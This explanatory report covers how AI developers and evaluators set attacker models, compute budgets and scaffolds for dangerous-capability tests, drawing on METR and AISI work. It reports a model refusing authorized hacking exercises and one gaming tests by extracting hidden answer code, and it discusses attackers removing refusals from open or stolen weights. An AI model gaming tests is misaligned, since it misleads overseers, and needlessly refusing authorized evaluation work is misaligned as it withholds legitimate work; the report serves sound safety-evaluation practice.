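What the attacker already knows also affects the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the path to causing harm to a ladder on which every attacker has already built some rungs. The evaluator needs to find out which missing rungs the model supplies. Zhang suggests giving the model hints on the steps the attacker could do alone, so that it doesn't fail the test at a step where a real attacker wouldn't have needed its help.

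A model that can't carry a novice through an entire attack might still supply the one step that an expert was missing. This complicates a shortcut in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. They advise developers to start with the easiest route to harm, such as a model that helps a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, because a model that can't do that is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That reasoning depends on the harder attacks requiring everything the easier ones do.

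### How the attacker reaches the model

An attacker's options also depend on how they access the model. With a chat window, a user can rewrite prompts, try again and use whatever tools the product includes. An API, which software uses to send requests to a model, also lets the user build a scaffold, connect tools and pay for many attempts in parallel. In both cases the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

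Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API. The user uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. This gives users all four kinds of elicitation, but only in the forms the developer offers, and the developer can inspect the examples before training.

Open weights remove those restrictions. Users can run the model without filters, train away its refusals and fine-tune it. NTIA, an American government agency that studied open models, notes that developers are also less able to monitor what users do. The remaining limits are the user's skill and hardware. Large models usually need a commercial data center, whose operator the authorities can contact, but a small model can run on equipment the user owns.

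Someone who steals a model's weights can use the same techniques, often on a stronger model, since the leading developers keep their best weights private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a thief gets a working capability immediately, without further research. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that an advanced attacker can copy the file without altering the original, so the developer may never find out.

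A developer's own staff may not need to steal anything, because their role may already give them access to unreleased models, training software and a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put malicious insiders at the same level as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though an insider usually has much less money and expertise.

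The people, time and budgets in the table come from RAND's five levels. The budgets cover an entire hacking operation, and elicitation would be only part of that. RAND doesn't assign routes of access to the levels, so the last column is an inference from the routes above.

| Attacker | Skill | Time and budget | Likely access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Chat, API, small open-weight models |
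| Professional hacker | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | API with own scaffold or fine-tuning, open weights |
| Criminal syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | The same, with many accounts and rented hardware |
| Insider | Varies | Much less than a syndicate | Internal models and tools, possibly the weights |
| Leading state agency | 100 people from several professions | One year, up to $10 million | Any public route, possibly stolen weights |
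| A top state's highest priority | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years, up to $1 billion | Any public route, probably stolen weights |

Evaluators should test the strongest method an attacker could plausibly use, even if the developer's product doesn't allow it. If a company offers a model only through chat but worries about misuse by states and can't protect its weights from them, its evaluation should include fine-tuning, because a state that stole the weights could fine-tune the model.

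Even small budgets buy a lot of computation. Zhang gives an April 2026 price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. At that price, an amateur with $1,000 could buy about 330 million tokens, more than six times the 50 million that the AI Security Institute allowed per attempt in its longer cyber tests.

At the other end, a state could spend $10 million or more on a single task. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a No Priors podcast interview, Noam Brown says that a $10 million budget would have achieved little with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Current models, he says, can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million. In his view, developers' safety policies don't specify which of these budgets an evaluator should use.

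The AI Security Institute describes the same change in its cyber tests. Until recently, a larger budget rarely helped, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. An evaluator with a much smaller budget than the attacker lost little accuracy then, but could now miss much of what a model can do.

### What the same attacker can do later

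An evaluation that matches the effort of an attacker with $10,000 estimates what that person could do with the model at the time of the test. A year later, the same person may be able to do more with the same model and budget.

First, if the cost of running a model halves every year, $10,000 will buy four times as many tokens after two years. An attacker with $10,000 could then use as many tokens as the evaluator would have expected from one with $40,000.

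The second reason is better methods, which attackers no longer have to invent or even understand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong AI models to build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks were harmless puzzles about what people believe, want and know. Each builder could practice on 5% of the questions, and the researchers then tested its scaffold on the full set. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and every combination of builder and software they tried produced some improvement.

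This means that a novice might get an expert-level scaffold by asking a newer model to write one. The gain probably won't be as large on dangerous tasks, though. The builders had practice questions with known answers, which somebody trying to make a weapon usually lacks. Much of the improvement also came from moving the reasoning out of the weaker model and into ordinary code, and on one of the four benchmarks the best scaffolds used rules that gave away the answers, which are seldom available in a real attack.

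### Testing again, and when it is too late

The usual remedy is to test the model again at intervals, so that each test has to cover only the time until the next one. Redwood Research treats a changing situation as a series of short periods in which conditions stay roughly the same. The developer makes a cautious estimate of what attackers can do in the current period, tests against it, and repeats the test when scaffolds or fine-tuning methods improve.

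Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between assessments. They suspect that rewriting the scaffold can expand what a coding agent can do without any change to the model, up to a ceiling set by the model. They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it. Qian and colleagues' results at least show that a new scaffold can greatly change a fixed model's score, which is reason enough to test the model again when a much better scaffold appears.

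To notice such changes, Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring public leaderboards and developer forums for techniques that work on similar models. This won't reveal methods that attackers keep private. Goemans and colleagues also warn that harm could arrive faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A re-testing plan is therefore more credible if the developer says beforehand what result would make it restrict the model.

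All of this depends on the developer still controlling the model. If a new test shows that a model on the developer's servers has become dangerous, the developer can strengthen the filters, switch off fine-tuning, limit access to verified users or shut the model down. If the weights are public, the developer can't do any of those things to the copies people already have. The result may still help hospitals and software companies prepare, and it may persuade the developer not to publish its next model. The same is true of stolen weights, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

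A single test before an open-weight release therefore has to cover every later period. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a red team to stand in for the whole field of AI research. The 100 contractors could keep up with lone attackers only because they could read about each new method and try it on the model before anyone did serious damage. Once the weights are public, an attacker can try a new method the day it appears.

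## Setting the compute budget

An evaluator who has picked an attacker to match has to turn that person's money and time into a limit on each attempt. The limit can be set in tokens, hours, money or turns (in one turn, the model writes a message, usually with a command for the computer to run). The evaluator has to choose the limit before knowing how much the model would have done with a higher one.

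### How a budget ends an attempt

The scaffold counts tokens and stops the model at the limit. In the results, an attempt that ran out of tokens looks the same as one in which the model had no workable approach.

Token use rises faster than most people expect because a language model has no memory between turns. On every turn the scaffold sends it the whole record so far, and all of that text counts again. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 6,000 on the third, so a budget of one million runs out after 31 turns. A budget of four million lasts 62 turns, only twice as many. Budgets in the millions are therefore smaller than they sound. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 a turn, most of them presumably from text the model had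 already read.

Long attempts also fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. To keep an attempt going, McFadyen and colleagues use context compaction. When the record passes 130,000 tokens, the model summarizes the earlier part, and the scaffold replaces that part with the summary. Without compaction, the attempt ends when the window is full, so a large budget may be useless. But a summary can leave out something the model needs later, such as a password it found on turn 12.

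### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with ten million tokens can use them serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on ten attempts of one million each. In a long attempt, the model can find its mistakes and build on its earlier work. With separate attempts, a bad early idea affects only the attempt in which it occurs.

A budget of ten million tokens can go to one long attempt or ten attempts of one million each, and the better choice depends on the task. If the task takes at least two million tokens, the ten shorter attempts will all fail, while the long one may succeed. If it takes 200,000 tokens and the model gets it right 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. A single long attempt could easily do worse, because the model may stick to a wrong answer.

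When a model makes ten parallel attempts at a task, somebody has to pick out the right answer. The usual score, pass@10, counts a task as solved if any of the ten answers is right, which assumes that the user can recognize it. A hacker can, because it's obvious when a break-in has worked, but a patient with ten different pieces of medical advice usually can't. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that reporting one model on one run systematically understates what people can get from AI, since users can sample several answers and different models are good at different questions. Their argument is strong for hacking and programming, but weaker wherever the user can't check the answers.

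### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much the budget matters on seven benchmarks. They used 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, but ran only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on all seven. The main experiment compared three successive Claude Opus models with three successive GPT-5 models on five benchmarks. Each model had the same scaffold and budget and made ten attempts at each task. For the other two benchmarks, which both test hacking, they reused results AISI had already collected in a similar way.

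The set-up was deliberately simple. Models had larger budgets and context compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A separate model ended the attempt if it judged that three answers in a row were equivalent. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and the attempt stopped at the first correct one. In the other half, the model received only confirmation that each answer had been saved.

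The table gives the average gains in percentage points. "Usual budget" is the highest limit the researchers found in common use. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together use the same budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
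| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of a larger budget, because the tested budget was only about 1.4 times the usual one. A gain of 1.3 points from that increase is equivalent to roughly nine points for a tenfold increase. All six models were still improving when they reached ten million tokens. The same calculation gives about one point per tenfold increase on SWE-Bench Pro, so scores there were close to flat.

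The AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis reports a gain of about 25% on these two software benchmarks, measured from a baseline of one million tokens. That baseline explains the apparent contradiction with the table. Most of the gain evidently comes before the highest published limits, so evaluators lose little by stopping at those limits but a lot by stopping at one million tokens.

HealthBench is the best evidence that more compute can be a waste. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added 0.3 points on the benchmark's own scale. But with ten separate attempts, 78% of conversations counted as solved, compared with 50% for one long attempt. The models nearly always ended up repeating themselves in the long attempts, while a fresh start produced a different answer.

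That doesn't mean the models had a lot of hidden medical ability. For this comparison, the researchers counted a conversation as solved if the best of a model's ten answers beat the median score. Picking out the best answer also required the doctors' marking scheme, which a patient wouldn't have.

On FrontierMath, by contrast, ten attempts barely beat one on average, and the three newest models in the main experiment (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten. Splitting a budget helps only once each attempt has enough tokens to finish the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook one at a combined budget of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they needed between 23 and 30 million. The FrontierMath result is tentative, though, because it comes from only 12 problems, and the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

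On the 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the end of the budget. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. A score that levels off can therefore mean that the test is too hard for the model or almost too easy, and the evaluator has to look at how high the score is to tell which.

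Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks where the researchers could compare this. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A tight cap therefore hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, which is a problem for anyone who tracks progress with the same budget every year. Brown's case for comparing models at matched budgets still holds, but the comparison has to include large budgets as well as small ones.

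McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one general scaffold and none of the more elaborate search methods. They also checked 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks and found that 42 didn't give a token limit, so readers of those 42 can't tell whether the models failed or ran out of tokens.

### Whether telling the model it is right inflates the score

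Feedback on correctness made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the scaffold reported whether the answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. There was no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

One objection to feedback is that it lets a model guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a model with no relevant knowledge will get the answer within four tries. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but guessing can work on other questions too. If a model can only narrow a treaty's date to the 1840s, it can try each of the ten years in turn. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of their improvement on that benchmark, and many of those submissions were short answers,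 which is at least compatible with some guessing.

But outside a test, people can often get this feedback themselves. A hacker can tell when they have got into a server, and a programmer can run the tests. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, as with running code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus would have to do the laboratory work to discover that a step was wrong. It might take weeks to fail, and even then they might not know which step was to blame. Telling the model the right answers in a biology test would therefore exaggerate how much it could help a novice, while withholding feedback in a hacking test would understate the danger.

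Even without feedback, the scoring in this experiment was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that another model could often pick out the best answer, which would recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

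An evaluator can run and report both versions. If that costs too much, the sensible rule is to give the model the feedback the attacker would have, and to count only the final answer when the attacker couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Hacking tests with 50 million tokens

Larger budgets matter most for safety decisions in hacking, where AISI has done much of its work. For its March 2026 paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran models on private hacking tasks with much more compute than usual, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. Models from November 2025 onward could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would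 have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens, or between five and six points per doubling. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, 25 times as many again.

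Even at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost roughly $3,550 per model, which may be a lot for a university group but is very little for a company deciding whether to release a model that cost many millions to train. Irregular's attempts mostly cost up to $20, with a few approaching $100.

The evidence covers only hacking, the samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets on all software engineering tasks. The nearly flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro suggests the same. Models can check their own work in both programming and hacking, so that ability can't fully explain the gains. An evaluator can't assume that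 a budget large enough for one subject will be large enough for another.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

In the July analysis, the AI Security Institute estimated how the token budget affects the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for the leading models on hacking tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

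The institute could plot the whole capability curve from one set of long runs. An evaluator can run every attempt to 50 million tokens, then find the result for a 2.5-million-token budget by counting only the successes within the first 2.5 million. This takes much less compute than a separate set of runs for each budget. The method has a small flaw, since a model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster and taken more risks.

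The budget also affected the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The institute had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months, though this conversion is rough because the earlier estimate covers a longer period. The difference would matter to a government planning its defenses.

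In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, because difficulty hardly changes between two minutes and half an hour. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, the increase from two hours to 14 is well outside that range and reflects a real difference in what the models can do.

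### Why longer tasks need more tokens

The horizon depends on the budget because long tasks use more tokens. The institute compared the human time for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^b

The exponent b was roughly between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens at the low end of that range and ten times as many at the high end. The pattern held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so the institute attributes it to the work the task requires and not just to wasted tokens.

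The institute also gives round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These don't fit the exponent. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. The Last Ones is a better guide. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is 1.5 million per human hour.

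A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for safety. A cap of 2.5 million tokens may be enough for a 20-minute exercise but far too small for a 20-hour attack. It makes more sense to scale the budget with the time a task takes a human, starting from about 1.5 million tokens per hour and allowing several times that, because most attempts will be less efficient than the best one.

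But tokens can't be the only limit. Under the power law, 20 times the budget should bring tasks at least 20 times as long within reach, yet the horizon of the leading models rose only about sevenfold. Some of the shortfall may come from how the institute estimated the horizon, but the models probably also failed many long tasks despite having enough tokens. The law describes how many tokens a successful attempt needs, and having that many doesn't guarantee success. The institute has also tested the law only in software and hacking, where individual tasks varied a lot around the trend.

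### Budgets in dollars

A token from one model can cost far more than a token from another. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Capping both models at ten million tokens gives them equal token budgets, but an attacker with $100 could buy 150 times as many input tokens from the cheaper one. A cap in dollars is therefore closer to the limit the attacker faces.

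FrontierML, a benchmark that the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, gives agents 21 long tasks, a computer to use for 12 hours and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), agents trained a model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one in 28% of the runs.

| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
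|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | not reported | 29.6 |

Opus gained about three points each time the budget doubled, with no sign of leveling off at $200, while Kimi gained less than one. The gap between them grew from 20 points to 29, so a reader who saw only the $10 results would have underestimated Opus's lead at larger budgets. Because the agents chose what to buy, the score depends partly on how well they spent the money, unlike the score on a test that only lets a model think for longer.

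On FrontierML, Opus was ahead of Kimi at both budgets, but changing the cap can also change which model comes first. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tested 12 agents on 48 computer science research tasks and found that the leading agent changed with the amount each could spend per run. Each agent had only one run per task, so these changes may be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who chooses the cap can look for one at which its own model comes first, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve of performance against budget.

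High spending doesn't prove that an evaluator tried hard. Hugging Face reports that on a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost about a ninth as much, $171, and scored 42%. The two agents used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show that extra spending would have been useless for either.

A dollar cap also gets looser over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, what costs $200 one year costs $20 to $40 the next. Much of the fall presumably comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, so the cost of running any one model probably falls more slowly. A dollar cap suits questions about what attackers can afford today, while a token cap is easier to hold steady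 from year to year. Evaluators can easily publish both figures.

### Spending as much as a human would cost

Any particular cap, such as 50 million tokens or $200, can look arbitrary. A more principled approach is to set the agent's compute budget at what it would cost to hire a skilled person for the same work.

The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. McFadyen and colleagues put the cost of the institute's tests on it at about $80 per run, less than 3% of the cost of the expert. A model that failed at $80 might well have succeeded at $3,000, and the agent would have been cheaper than the expert at any total below that amount.

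The full version of this method needs two curves, one for the agent's score at each level of spending and one for the human's. Agents tend to be ahead at small budgets because they produce something quickly, but humans tend to catch up because they keep finding improvements after agents stop finding them. *RE-Bench*, an earlier benchmark with seven machine-learning research tasks, compared agents with 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts were narrowly ahead when both had eight. An evaluator can make the same comparison in dollars instead of hours, as long as it includes the cost of experiments as well as wages and tokens.

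The budget at which the curves cross, sometimes called the expenditure horizon, is a natural cap for an evaluation of ordinary economic use. Above that budget, an employer would get better work from a person, so the agent's performance matters less. Evaluators can also compare two models by their expenditure horizons.

The method is hard to carry out because the human curve requires experts who are willing to spend days on a test, and their results vary. The method also ignores people who work with an agent, which is how many people would use one. As models improve, the agent may do better than the human at every budget, which would leave no crossing point to use as a cap.

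Evaluations for misuse have a more basic problem, because the method assumes that the person could hire an expert instead. A radicalized student can't advertise for a virologist to help with an attack the way a company can advertise for a security engineer at $150 an hour, and would risk arrest by asking one. An agent that costs five times as much as an expert may still be the only help the student can get, so the evaluator should set the cap at what the student could spend, even if an employer would have hired a person at a much lower cost.

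## Choosing prompts, tools and scaffolds

A model with a budget of 50 million tokens can still fail because the scaffold cut off the end of the instructions, or because it stopped to ask a question when nobody was there to answer. Fixing too few of these problems understates what the model can do, but an evaluator who fixes every failure will end up solving the test for the model. In 2024, METR published guidelines on which failures to fix. It hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

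### METR's procedure

The guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with moderate elicitation, without doing all of that work themselves. Evaluators fix the obvious problems, then treat each remaining failure according to how easily someone else could fix it.

The first step is basic elicitation, which gives the model at least some fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, along with the best scaffold available. The model must at least be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long for its context window. It also shouldn't be noticeably worse than previous-generation models at basic skills such as following instructions. If it is, the problem is probably in the set-up. An evaluator with several versions of the model or scaffold should use the one that scores highest.

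The evaluator then does most of the work on a development set, a group of tasks for trying out improvements, and takes the score from a separate test set. METR's companion protocol suggests developing on its public tasks and testing on its private ones. The hypothetical developer with 40 hacking exercises might keep all 40 for the test and write another 20 for development. The evaluator runs the model on the development tasks, reads the failed runs, and identifies the most important causes of failure. The evaluator then changes the prompt, the scaffold or the model to address those causes and runs the tasks again.

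Fixing failures could go on indefinitely, because each fix lets the model get far enough to fail in a new way. An agent that used to stop at the first spreadsheet may now reach the ninetieth and lose track of its notes. METR therefore lets the evaluator stop after fixing all the spurious failures and dealing with every other major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five largest is enough.

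Suppose 50 practice runs fail. Five causes account for 42 of the failures, and the other eight each have a different cause. The evaluator addresses the five, reruns everything, and gets 15 failures of new kinds. Development can end once the evaluator has fixed any of the 15 that are spurious. A good-faith attempt to address a cause is enough, since some failures reflect a real lack of ability.

The main advantage of this rule is that an outsider can easily check whether an evaluator followed it. But the number five is as much a guess as the rest of the guidelines. The five largest causes might explain 90% of the failures in one evaluation and 30% in another.

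### One failed run of each kind

METR sorts failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. In the library task from earlier, a model has to find the branch with the largest drop in children's loans. It can fail in any of these three ways.

In one run, the model writes a sensible plan, asks the librarian whether to go ahead, and waits for a reply until the attempt ends. This failure is spurious. Any attentive reader of the record could see what went wrong without knowing much about spreadsheets. The model does the same thing on other tasks, and adding a sentence to the prompt saying that nobody will reply fixes the problem on every task. Bugs also cause spurious failures, such as when the grading program rejects a correct answer because it contains a comma.

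In another run, the model reads all 144 files but takes a column headed "JF" to mean journals and films instead of junior fiction, so it names the wrong branch. METR would call this a real failure, because the model lacked a fact that only this task requires. The evaluator could explain the abbreviation in the prompt, but that would give away part of the answer. Under the guidelines, a prompt can include facts that are useful on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work.

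A model might check every file by two methods and run out of tokens in the ninth year of records. A prompt telling it to check less would fix this run, but could cause careless mistakes on tasks where checking matters.

| Kind of failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it | Fix it and run the task again, repair the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
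| Real | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Fix it in a way that should also work on other tasks, or decide to repair it whenever it occurs | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator decided during development to repair it |

Treating spurious failures generously makes sense in a test of danger, because an attacker would notice that the model was waiting for permission and fix the problem within minutes. Deciding on tradeoffs during development also stops the evaluator from choosing whichever treatment gives the more convenient score.

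Sorting failures still takes judgment. For example, METR advises against treating a browsing tool's inability to display one particular website as a bug, even though it looks like one, because special code for a single site is likely to be useless elsewhere. A developer that wanted a low score could also label failures "real" to avoid fixing them. To make this harder, METR requires a written explanation of every failed test run. An outsider can compare each explanation with the transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their results.

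### Red flags and the final declaration

Before reporting a score, the evaluator checks it for signs of error. The success rate should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a few successes on very hard ones suggest that a lucky guess is enough to pass. METR would also be suspicious of a task on which six attempts scored 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, because the instructions might have two plausible readings or the agent might sometimes crash.

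A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that the evaluator has fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. The guidelines also treat it as evidence of gaming if the score falls significantly after the evaluator removes or repeats runs, because fixing spurious failures should only raise the score. To check the whole procedure, the evaluator applies it to a familiar model, such as GPT-4, and sees whether the result is reasonable.

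The evaluators finish by writing a report and declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tests the declaration by trying to get a better score. The declaration covers only known methods, and METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works extremely well.

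### Reading 6,390 transcripts

The AI Security Institute published its own protocol, a checklist for its researchers, in July 2025. It is closer to general advice on running experiments than to METR's rules for sorting failures. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis to do, and run a small pilot study. They keep tuning data out of the test, fix "egregious" failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report which techniques didn't work, so colleagues don't waste time on them. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and expects its advice on the craft to change.

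A separate AISI case study shows how much an evaluator can miss by looking only at scores. Researchers gave nine models from two unnamed developers ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises and examined the 6,390 transcripts. All the models used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

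Another model, B4, refused to engage with the exercises in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually typed its apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve exercises it hadn't tried. For the newest model from the same developer, 31% of transcripts contained warnings about the developer's usage policy, so its 55% may be too low as well.

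Three older models tried and then gave up. They said the task was impossible, asked for help, or told the user how to finish it. One wrote a long resignation letter. Three of the models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Each time they didn't, the scaffold inserted a message telling them to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the record. AISI thinks better prompts might help. It also found that one developer's reasoning models had hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high."

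The researchers didn't rerun the exercises with these faults fixed, so nobody knows by how many points each fault lowered the scores. B4's refusals still make its score useless as evidence of safety.

### METR's practice in 2026

METR now follows a shorter version of its 2024 procedure, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run six attempts at each test task, or about 1,000 in total. This could in theory take a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because servers break and tasks need repairs. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and searches the transcripts for cheating, using software and human reviewers.

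How evaluators score cheating can change the result more than the choice of scaffold. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had run in ReAct. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate as 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

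METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might therefore give evaluators more honest attempts to score, which would be better than arguing afterwards about how to score the dishonest ones.

METR has also relied on less standardized evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one machine-learning task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. A scaffold that suits a single task unusually well or badly can distort the whole conclusion, whereas in a suite of 150 tasks some of those distortions cancel out. But a suite is of little use once models can complete nearly all its tasks, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues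 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

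There is a good case for publishing both the standard and the adapted scores. With only the standard scores, a reader would rank Fable ahead of Astra and might assume that nearly a third of the test was beyond Astra's abilities, which Astra's adapted score of 100% disproves. A reader who saw only that adapted score might decide that Astra was far ahead, but these figures don't show what Fable would score in a set-up adapted to Fable.

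How well the 100% result measures the model's ability also depends on what the adaptation did. Keeping a record of the model's earlier reasoning would be fair help on almost any task, but advice on how to solve this kind of puzzle would be much closer to solving it for the model.

To find out whether a model can do something, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. For comparisons, it recommends one shared scaffold or a fixed group of scaffolds chosen in advance. Building a separate scaffold for each combination of model and task would elicit the most capability, but OpenAI considers that impractical.

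OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding tool, because users are likely to rely on it. This is a poor rule for ranking OpenAI's models against competitors' models, since OpenAI benefits from a scaffold designed around its own, but it is a reasonable minimum for safety tests. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the scaffold used context compaction, so a test without it would have understated the danger.

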